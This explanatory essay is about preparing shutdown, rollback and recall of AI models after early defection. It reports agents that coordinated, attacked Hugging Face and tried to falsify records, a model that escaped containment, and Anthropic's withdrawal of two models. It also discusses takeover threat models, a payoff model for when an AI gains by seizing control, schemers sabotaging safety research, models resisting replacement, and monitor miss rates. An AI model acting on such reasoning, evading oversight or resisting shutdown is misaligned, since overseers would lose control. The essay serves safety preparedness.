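# Prepared shutdown, rollback and recall of AI models after an early defection

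## Early AI defection and the means to respond to it

An AI system defects early when it acts against its developer or operator before AI systems as a group could succeed in taking control. Such an incident can do real damage, but it also reveals the danger while there is still time to prevent its worst form, so writers on AI risk call it a warning shot. How much the warning helps depends on what people can then do. They might replace the model everywhere with an older one within hours, or they might find that nobody knows where all the copies are or who has the authority to order them shut down. Recall capacity refers to the technical, organisational and legal means, prepared beforehand, to withdraw a model and replace it.

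The best-documented case so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, with software tools and the freedom to take many steps on their own, and intended each agent to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. This was far from a bid for power, but it was still early defection, because the agents broke through controls that their operator had set and looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done.

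OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she doubted that another warning this clear would come before it is too late, because later agents could hide their tracks better and companies could gloss over what they find.

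### Models, copies and versions

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the program's output scores well on whatever the developer has chosen to reward. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers do not write the individual weights, and they can only partly predict what the model will do in a new situation by inspecting them.

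Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and giving it something to work on. A company runs thousands of copies in parallel. Each running copy, or instance, has its own conversation or task and is separate from the others unless something connects them. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints. Further training from one checkpoint can produce several models that behave differently. A version is a set of weights that the developer treats as a distinct model, usually under a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployment is a setting in which a version is used, such as a public chat service, another firm's product that calls the model over the internet, or the developer's own research.

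The same version of a model can be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, was also sold as a product. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that screen the public service for dangerous activity. Most of the attack came from a second model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

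Ending one instance of a model only means stopping a program, but ending the model means stopping every instance in every deployment, securing the stored weights, and finding the checkpoints and anything else trained from them. OpenAI's response to that prototype shows why the distinction matters, even for a model that had no customers and that only a small number of its own staff had ever used. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the test from running. By July 23, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked down the weights. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed.

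Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same faults. If one copy embezzles money, every other copy would probably do so in the same position, whereas a firm that catches one human accountant embezzling learns rather little about its others. A single incident is thus evidence about all the copies, and removing only the one that misbehaved fixes almost nothing.

The qualification "in the same position" matters because thousands of copies can share a flaw that shows in only a few of them. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which the 1,200 on the message board were a small fraction, and the ones that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Shared weights also do not fully explain the 700 attackers, since more than one model was involved and the agents were passing methods to one another. Safeguards can have common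 weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that stacking several protections helps only to the extent that they do not all fail under the same conditions.

### A population that waits

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2022 how a large population of AI copies might defeat humanity. He assumed that the copies would coordinate to do this, and set aside why they would want to. The systems in his scenario have roughly human ability rather than superintelligence, and each can do what a person working remotely from a computer could do.

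The AI systems' strength comes from their numbers. Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system takes about 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and somewhere between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough guesses about a system built around 2036, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off, because it requires only that training takes far more computation than running a copy. Readers asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Karnofsky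 answered that once a system had proved transformative, at least as much money again would probably be available to run it.

In the scenario, these systems spread mainly because people deploy them for profit. Companies put copies into research, trading and management, and later let them operate vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. The AI systems mostly behave well. An open revolt at this stage would fail because people could attack or switch off the relatively few sites that house most of the servers. The systems therefore first need somewhere to run that is safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggested that they might rent servers through human allies, or stay on a company's own machines while appearing to do their jobs. He compared the situation to a civil war, in which a population that wants to rebel avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it sees a real chance of winning together.

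AI systems do not always wait, so some defections come early. Karnofsky expected scattered incidents in which an AI system is caught stealing, lying or exploiting a security hole because of bugs or unusual circumstances, but he did not expect them to make the world stop using AI. Events since July 2026 fit that expectation reasonably well. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the development of new models while it overhauled its research systems. Its public products stayed available.

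Karnofsky guessed that there would be some warning signs of an AI takeover, but questioned whether people could therefore "nip it in the bud." He noted that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see an opportunity to win together.

One reader objected that the comparison fails because the sides in a civil war have competing interests, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have every reason to unite against it. The objection is fair when everyone can see the danger, but it is weaker in Karnofsky's scenario, where the scale of the threat stays ambiguous for a long time. Events before the attack on Hugging Face give his view some support. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised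 message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counted several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

The same reader also asked why the AI systems would cooperate at all, since even small differences between their goals might set them against one another. Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear answer, but he thought cooperation at least reasonably likely if developers build all the systems by very similar processes. The less well the systems coordinate, the more often one of them will act too soon and give people a warning.

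### The failure without a recovery

Three years earlier, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had described a related danger that does not require a conspiracy. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that training keeps whatever scores well, and that a system that mainly seeks influence will score well because a good score is how it gets into use. Developers could therefore end up with many influence-seeking systems without intending any. Testing would not easily expose these systems, because looking harmless also helps them gain influence.

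At first such systems gain influence by being useful, but now and then one fails badly. Christiano imagined an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources to avoid being switched off after people detect its misconduct. People would understand the general problem but struggle to judge its size, and precautions would be expensive, so a serious response might have to wait for a clear warning shot. He added that if people are good at catching small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

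Christiano wrote that the world eventually reaches a point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". "Correlated" means that many automated systems fail together, from the same cause or from causes that feed one another. He thought it would probably begin with a local shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response. Their failure worsens the disturbance and exposes other systems to conditions unlike their training, where they start to fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Influence-seeking systems also have a reason to change their behavior at this point, because they used to gain by playing along with human institutions and now gain more by securing a place in whatever comes afterwards. No system has to persuade another to join in, because the same change in incentives affects all of them.

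In Christiano's scenario, the AI systems remain active after the disaster and are too capable for people to get rid of, whereas after an ordinary industrial disaster people can switch off the machinery, repair it and start again. He also described how the same outcome could come about without a visible catastrophe, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing obeys it. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that once people have handed their work to an enormous number of AI systems, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose reversing it.

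Neither man was predicting this. Karnofsky assumed hostile AI for the sake of argument. Christiano wrote in the discussion under his 2019 essay that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher in that discussion, doubted that the world would stay half-broken for long, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly everything. But his objection also depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened.

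### What has to be ready before the first incident

For a first incident to be of use, the means to respond must exist before it happens, because there may be little time afterwards. In July the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI's alarm led to an investigation on July 19, six days after the intrusion had ended. Even the weeks after a first incident may not be long enough for repairs. On September 20 another of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July proved insufficient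 and that the company paused training for the second time.

Responding to an early defection first requires withdrawal, the ability to end all use of a model by customers, by partners and inside the developer. Developers can also make milder deployment corrections, such as limiting some users. Something else must then take over the model's work, whether an earlier version (rollback) or another fallback such as a rival's model, ordinary software or people. Triggers are conditions, stated in advance, that oblige a named person or system to take a stated action, so that the decision is not left to whoever is on call. Authority covers who may lawfully order a shutdown and whom the order binds. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users after the US government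 ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. The people who hold this authority must also be willing to use it, even though businesses, governments and armed forces may depend on the model.

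## What a warning is worth without the means to act

An early defection prevents nothing by itself. It has to come while people can still stop the AI systems involved, and someone has to recognize it as a sign of a wider danger. The response then has to reach the dangerous copies in time, and someone has to decide to use it. If one of these steps fails, the later harm goes ahead much as it would have without a warning, so the value of a warning is a product:

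value of a warning = P(early) × P(recognized) × P(reach) × P(decision) × loss avoided

P(early) is the chance that a serious defection comes before AI systems as a group could succeed. P(recognized) is the chance that people then understand what they have seen. P(decision) is the chance that someone orders a response, and P(reach) is the chance that the response reaches every dangerous copy in time. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. The loss avoided is the harm that a fully successful response would prevent. The formula leaves out losses from false alarms.

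Flood planners already value warnings in this way. *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, a report published by the British government, starts with the damage that households could avoid if everything went well. It multiplies this by the share of people at risk who get the warning early enough to act, and by the shares of households that are available to respond, able to respond, and effective when they do. Planners can estimate these shares by asking households what they did in past floods. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so any numbers in the AI version are guesses.

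Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that P(early) is 0.6, P(recognized) is 0.7, P(reach) is 0.5 and P(decision) is 0.4. Their product is about 0.08, so on average the warning would save about 8% of what a fully successful response would save. Now suppose that the developer rehearses withdrawal and settles beforehand who decides, which raises P(reach) to 0.9 and P(decision) to 0.8. The product rises to about 30%, even though the AI systems defect no earlier and people are no better at understanding what they see. Either improvement alone would have raised it to only 15 to 17%.

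An early defection is useful as a warning only if the company notices it, has a way to stop the model, and is willing to use it. A company that notices every defection within a minute and has a switch that stops every copy gains nothing from either if nobody will use the switch.

### Where the chain can break

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to expect some early defections. Weaker systems are easier to correct. They are also worse at predicting when they will be caught, so they are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them. If AI systems tend to seek power in ways their developers did not intend, the tendency should therefore appear first in fairly weak ones. Carlsmith would rather have such incidents sooner than later, because early ones are easier to control and leave researchers more time to understand them.

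How much time a warning leaves to act depends on how fast AI is improving. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government's ability to respond to AI threats, says the best time to intervene is before an intelligence explosion, when AI systems that do AI research would make progress accelerate rapidly. An incident during the explosion might come too late to help, even if AI systems could not yet take control. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree about whether people would probably detect a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended) before it was in control.

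People can fail to recognize a warning even when the evidence is in plain view, as happened with the alert OpenAI received before the July attack. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, said in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that people often dismiss such behavior in commercial systems as "glitches". She described a gradual loss of control in which a model might withhold information, then actively mislead people, and then act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes adopting indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of a developing threat. The institute sorts incidents into five severity levels so that policymakers know when to pause and intervene.

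A problem can also seem to go away. Carlsmith pointed out that penalizing a model for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that would get detected. More capable models are generally better at predicting what people will notice, so developers may see less misbehavior as models improve, whether or not anyone has fixed its cause. They could then conclude that the earlier incidents came from a lack of intelligence and that better models had solved the problem.

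As for reach, Carlsmith noted that a laboratory can simply shut down a system it sees trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but that a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers could be very hard to eradicate. IST's severity scale moves from level 3 to level 4 at roughly this point. People can still reverse what has happened at level 3, but that ability starts to break down at level 4, where the AI system may be concealing what it does and working against the safety measures. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which shows that a developer may be unable to stop a system even on its own computers.

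Speed is the main advantage of withdrawal over other responses. If the time between the first serious incident and very capable AI is short, researchers may not learn much from the incident, and legislators will probably not pass a law in time. But Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Ben Garfinkel, noted that people can decide quickly to recall a product. P(reach) therefore depends heavily on work done before the incident.

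People must also decide to act on the warning. Carlsmith expected that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious people would know that certain AI systems seek power in some circumstances, but that others would still use them for profit or advantage, or because they thought the risk small. He compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at high levels from the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledged many differences, including that harm from AI could be much more immediate and easier to trace to its source. Fear may also keep people from acting. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky suggested that people could hesitate to attack AI systems with enough weapons and human allies, as they hesitate today to attack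 many fairly small countries. Withdrawing a model that a large part of the economy relies on would also be expensive.

The loss avoided by withdrawing a model is easy to overestimate. Withdrawal does nothing about a rival's model with the same fault, or about a successor that the same company trains in the same way. If it only delays a catastrophe by a year, its benefit is that year plus whatever people achieve in it, which could be a great deal or almost nothing.

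### An AI that expects to be withdrawn

The example raised P(reach) and P(decision) and left P(early) unchanged. That would be reasonable for floods, since installing sirens in a town does not change when the river rises. But an AI system that understands its situation might well change its behavior in response to similar preparations, and that could change P(early). The product is still correct when its factors affect one another, but it is no longer safe to change one and assume the others stay the same.

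Preparation that helps a developer reach every copy of a model should also make the decision to withdraw it easier, because a developer with a tested fallback loses less by doing so. The worry is that better recall capacity could also lead to fewer warnings. If an AI system expects its first defection to end in the withdrawal of every copy, it has a good reason not to defect until it can win.

The idea that a misaligned AI would wait is much older than current models. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes the usual version. Below some level of ability, an AI system gains by appearing friendly, because its programmers then have less reason to shut it down or change its goals. Once it can resist them, it no longer needs to pretend. Carlsmith added that the period of open misbehavior could be very short or might not occur at all. Understanding why power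 is useful may take much the same kind of intelligence as understanding how to avoid getting caught. If so, a system that learns one will soon learn the other.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed in 2016, arguing that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn to have human values than to learn to fake them, because lies quickly become hard to maintain. If he is right, systems with bad values should often reveal them while they are still weak, whatever consequences they expect.

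A different argument holds that the prospect of shutdown makes an AI act sooner. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modeled an AI system that earns a reward *r* in every time step while it runs. It values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. In each step there is a probability *p* that people shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. Alternatively, it can seize control once, at a cost *C*, and then run forever. The two choices are worth:

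staying cooperative = *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

seizing control at once = γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50 times *r* and seizing control about 99 times *r*, less the cost. The AI system therefore gains by seizing control unless doing so costs more than about 49 steps of reward. If people never shut it down, cooperation is worth 100 times *r* and it gains nothing by seizing control. Waiting does not help, because the risk of shutdown is the same in every step, so the only choice is between acting immediately and never acting.

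Saklakov argued that if an AI system would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, rational people who understood this would try to shut it down first, and no stable peace would be possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same situation as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects that they may try to shut it down.

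The model has a serious limitation for the present question, because it assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. A world in which every attempt succeeds has no warning shots. But it is easy to add a probability *q* that the attempt succeeds and to assume that failure ends in permanent shutdown. If the attempt costs nothing else, it is worth 99*q* times *r*, and the AI system should try as soon as that exceeds the value of cooperating. With γ still at 0.99, this gives:

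| Chance of shutdown per step, if the AI cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that justifies an immediate attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100*r* | none is high enough |
| 0.01 | 50*r* | 51% |
| 0.05 | 17*r* | 17% |
| 0.10 | 9*r* | 9% |

An AI system that expects people to shut it down soon, whatever it does, has reason to try defecting even at bad odds. An attempt with a 9% chance of success will probably fail, and if people catch it, they will have their warning.

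The two arguments concern different kinds of shutdown. A shutdown that comes only after a defection lowers *q*, the chance that the defection succeeds, and so favors waiting. A shutdown that comes regardless, such as one to make way for a newer model, raises *p* and favors acting early. Recall capacity is mainly the first kind, since people hold it in reserve. Ordinary commercial replacement is the second kind and happens with or without preparation. A developer that often withdraws well-behaved models, perhaps out of caution, would also raise *p*.

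The extended model still omits the important possibility that an AI system's chance of success may grow. If the system expects its odds to improve quickly compared with the risk of replacement, it should wait even when *p* is fairly high.

An early misaligned model might also have better options than an open attempt. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* tells a story set in 2028 about a misaligned model that knows it cannot take over its company, let alone the world, and expects more capable successors to make it obsolete. It still never makes a visible attempt, because none of the security holes it finds is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. Instead it quietly sabotages some of the company's safety research. The company's leaders see no major incident and carry on, and a later model takes over. In this story P(early) is zero, although the early model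 was misaligned and had little to lose.

Such a model gains from a successor's victory only if the successor will do something for it. Researchers at Redwood Research doubted that it could count on this. Two misaligned models may have quite different goals, they cannot strike a bargain before the later one exists, and a model that secretly tried to shape its successor's goals would face the same technical problem that its own developer failed to solve. They proposed that people offer to pay early models for revealing their misalignment, for example through a foundation that spends money on the model's behalf. If this worked, people could get a warning without a model having to defect.

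Little evidence exists on how actual models weigh the chance of withdrawal against the benefits of patience. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts laboratory experiments in which some models that faced replacement acted against the company they were working for. There is little sign that the July agents were weighing these considerations. Better recall capacity probably has little effect on the number of warnings from models like these, but it should matter more for systems that plan further ahead.

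Even then, the drop in early defections would have to be large to make preparation counterproductive. In the invented example, better preparation multiplied P(reach) × P(decision) by 3.6, so P(early) would have to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.17 before the warning was worth less than it had been without the preparation. Fewer early defections would also have some benefits. An AI system that keeps waiting keeps doing its job, and its developer may replace it or learn to detect its intentions before its chance comes. The bad case is that AI systems wait successfully and grow in number and ability while people treat the lack of defections as evidence of safety.

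### Whether a usable warning will come at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence, are skeptical about warnings of any kind. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. A disaster that leaves survivors able to respond would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it.

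Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defense. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say the model was too stupid to see through the trick and a smarter one is the solution. Either way, the disaster would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares consider most dangerous.

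They also doubt that developers could learn the right lesson even if they wanted to. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The engineers could do this because they understood every component. When an AI model does something unexpected, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it.

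Recall capacity is meant for the systems that come before superintelligence, which are capable enough to defect but still weak enough to stop. It is not meant for a superintelligence that has already turned on people, where P(early) is zero by definition. How long the earlier period will last and how much will happen in it are uncertain, though the July attack already falls within it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI among three questions the book leaves open.

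Yudkowsky and Soares would not really dispute this. When asked whether there will be warning shots, they answer "Maybe", and they say warnings will be much more useful if people start preparing now. They mostly mean preparing governments to ban superintelligence, but two of their historical cases are also relevant to recall capacity. For years before COVID-19, many biosecurity experts worried about accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought the mere possibility should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 they found such work continuing largely unrestricted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials had already wanted to and now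 had an excuse. On this view, people tend to respond to a shock with whatever they already had ready, whether or not it fits.

Their worry about wrong lessons is harder to answer, and events since July lend it some support. OpenAI's security upgrades after the attack did not keep another model from getting out in September. Withdrawal has the advantage of not requiring a correct diagnosis. A developer can withdraw a model before anyone knows why it misbehaved, just as an airline can ground a type of aircraft on the day of a crash and look for the cause afterwards. But the airline's investigators usually find the cause and say when the aircraft may fly again. If nobody can find the fault in the model, its developer has to choose between keeping it switched off indefinitely and releasing a successor that may have the same fault.

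## Withdrawing a model from all its deployments

Withdrawing a commercial AI model is complicated because it usually runs in several places at once, and no single organization controls all of them. The developer offers it in apps and sells access over the internet. Cloud companies resell that access, some customers may run the model on private networks, and the developer's own staff use it for programming and research.

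In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from customers worldwide within hours. This is the best evidence so far of how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. The idea of preparing for such a withdrawal is a few years older.

### Deployment corrections

In 2023, most plans for preventing AI catastrophes relied on testing a model before its release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described what a developer could do if the tests missed a danger, and gave several reasons to expect that they would. For example, a deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it ended. A model can also become more dangerous after its release even if its weights stay the same, such as when users find a better way to run it as an agent.

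Politicians were already talking about recalls. O'Brien and colleagues cited a Senate hearing that year at which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others had discussed how to get dangerous models off the market. They added a set of milder measures, so that a developer would not have to choose between doing nothing and cutting everyone off:

| Type of restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
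| Users | Block certain people, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Frequency of access | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications |
| Capabilities | Filter the output, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop it from setting itself new tasks |
| Uses | Bar it from high-stakes work, from browsing the web or from running other software |
| Shutdown | Take it off the market, cut power to its servers, delete it, or forbid its return until an independent review |

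A developer can combine these measures. In one fictional case, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, which makes agents built on its model practical for the first time. Someone then uses such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company lowers the limit again for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts this restriction months later.

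The milder measures mostly suit cases like this one, where the danger comes from users. If the model itself is acting against its developer, closing one user's account changes little, because every other user is using the same weights. Removing the model's access to the web or other software would help more, provided the developer has guessed correctly which abilities the model needs.

O'Brien and colleagues divided the work into four stages, modeled on how security teams handle computer break-ins. Most of the work is preparation. The developer decides which dangers justify which restrictions and who may order them. It also agrees with customers on what will replace the model wherever an interruption could hurt someone. During monitoring, staff watch how the model behaves and sort real incidents from false alarms. False alarms must be rare enough that people keep taking alarms seriously.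 Execution means containing the harm and then repairing its cause, which can take much longer.

In the recovery stage, the developer decides whether the model can return. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a very high bar for any model capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outsiders testing the repair. They also proposed writing exceptions into service contracts, because many guarantee that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time, which puts pressure on the developer to bring a dangerous model back too soon.

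Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and elevators all have emergency shutdowns. AI companies might need one too, in case a model deceives people or seeks power, somebody misuses it catastrophically, or its social or economic effects become severe. Companies may hesitate to use it, because a shutdown can break customers' products, which in some industries could cause deaths, and customers may leave for a less careful competitor. Earlier shutdowns were easier because few customers had come to depend on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. Regulation, industry standards and financial help could make future shutdowns more likely. Companies might pool the losses from a recall, as shipowners already do with some of their risks.

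Their fictional example of an emergency shutdown comes close to an early defection. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The model concludes that it needs more computing power, so it hacks into other users' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own task. From 1 a.m. about 15% of users' requests get unrelated replies. Complaints set off an automatic limit, which cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers, but those customers keep getting strange replies. By 5 a.m. the security team knows there has been a hack but not who is behind it. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down. Only afterwards does the team discover that the model was the hacker. The company cancels further training and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

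The automatic limit failed to end the attack because it left the essential customers connected. The team leader succeeded because the plan allowed a shutdown without a diagnosis or the chief executive's approval. In another case, a company considers a similar exception, keeping a model available to approved customers while outsiders are defeating its filters. It drops the idea because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

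### Who can stop a model, and where

When someone uses a model over the internet, their software sends a request that names the model. The provider's computers check the sender's account and pass the request to a server with the model's weights loaded. The developer could stop the model by switching off those servers, but refusing every request that names it is quicker. An agent sends a new request for each step of its work, so it halts at the next step once requests are refused. Any programs it has already started on other machines keep running.

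The developer controls every part of its own apps, from the menu to the servers, so it can refuse requests or move users to another model without asking anyone. The main risks are that staff will delay the withdrawal for hours while they decide what to tell customers, or will forget an older app or test page that still leads to the same model.

Other firms' software uses the model through an application programming interface (API). The developer can close the API as quickly as it can close its own apps, but customers' software written for that model may then stop working, or keep running on a substitute model whose answers nobody has checked. The developer often cannot warn the people affected, because they are its customers' customers and it does not know who they are.

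Customers can also stop AI agents themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems. Such a tool protects the firm that uses it but leaves the model running for everyone else.

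Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft sell access to models through their own platforms, so the developer has to ask them to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommended agreeing beforehand on a shared plan for who must inform whom and who decides. Some partners hold the weights themselves, and contracts should oblige them to follow the developer's decision. The developer also needs an up-to-date list of everyone with access, how they get it and where the model runs. Without one, it could shut down its own service and leave the model running at a partner.

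Cloud companies own the data centers where most large deployments run, so they can often stop a model when its developer cannot or will not. They may also be able to identify who is running it. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a direct telephone line between law enforcement and the cloud companies for such cases.

Some customers, such as armed forces, may want a model on a closed network with no outside connection. The developer cannot refuse requests there, because it never receives them. It has to ask the customer to shut the model down, and may have no way to check that the customer did. A contract can require the customer to comply, but a customer in the middle of an operation might well delay the shutdown. The developer could instead make the model stop running unless someone enters a new license key every week. Customers who chose a closed network to avoid depending on outsiders would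 probably object.

A customer can also end its own use of a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In early March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. The declaration required the US military to stop using the company's models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Internal use should be the simplest to end, since one company owns the model and the computers and makes the decision. It is probably also the easiest to overlook. Employees may reach a model through research systems that bypass the checks on the public service, and agents working there may have access to the code and computers that the company uses to train other models. OpenAI's July incident began in such a setting, and when the company shut down the models involved, it at first missed a checkpoint.

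OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. OpenAI said this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The procedure still depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every run and missed half of the 40 in every run.

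### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers to block dangerous requests.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. US officials learned of their report. Citing Politico, Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

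The government then issued an order under its export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported that the White House had given executives less than 90 minutes.

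Anthropic announced at 8:50 p.m. that it had suspended both models. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes a copy of the notice. But Fable 5 was still answering at 9:01 p.m., when Willison used it, according to his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison then ran a script that sent it "hi" about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply just before 9:58, and the 37th failed at 9:59 with an error message that recommended Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful Anthropic model.

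For this user, the shutdown took effect 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. If the 90 minutes ran from the same moment, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours. The user got a "not found" error, which a server normally returns when someone requests a model that does not exist. The error is consistent with the developer blocking requests that name the model, but it does not show whether the weights were still loaded on the servers.

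The resellers had to act too. At 9:26 p.m. AWS posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Firms that had built Fable 5 into their products followed. The note-taking service Notion announced at 11:04 p.m. that it had disabled the model, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Netlify, which hosts websites, posted at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). These delays did not keep Fable 5 running, since Netlify was only passing requests to a service that was by then rejecting them.

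Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model closely related to the withdrawn ones, and some of them kept that access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two, the networking company Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which was about to join the program, learned that it would not get access. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep the preview.

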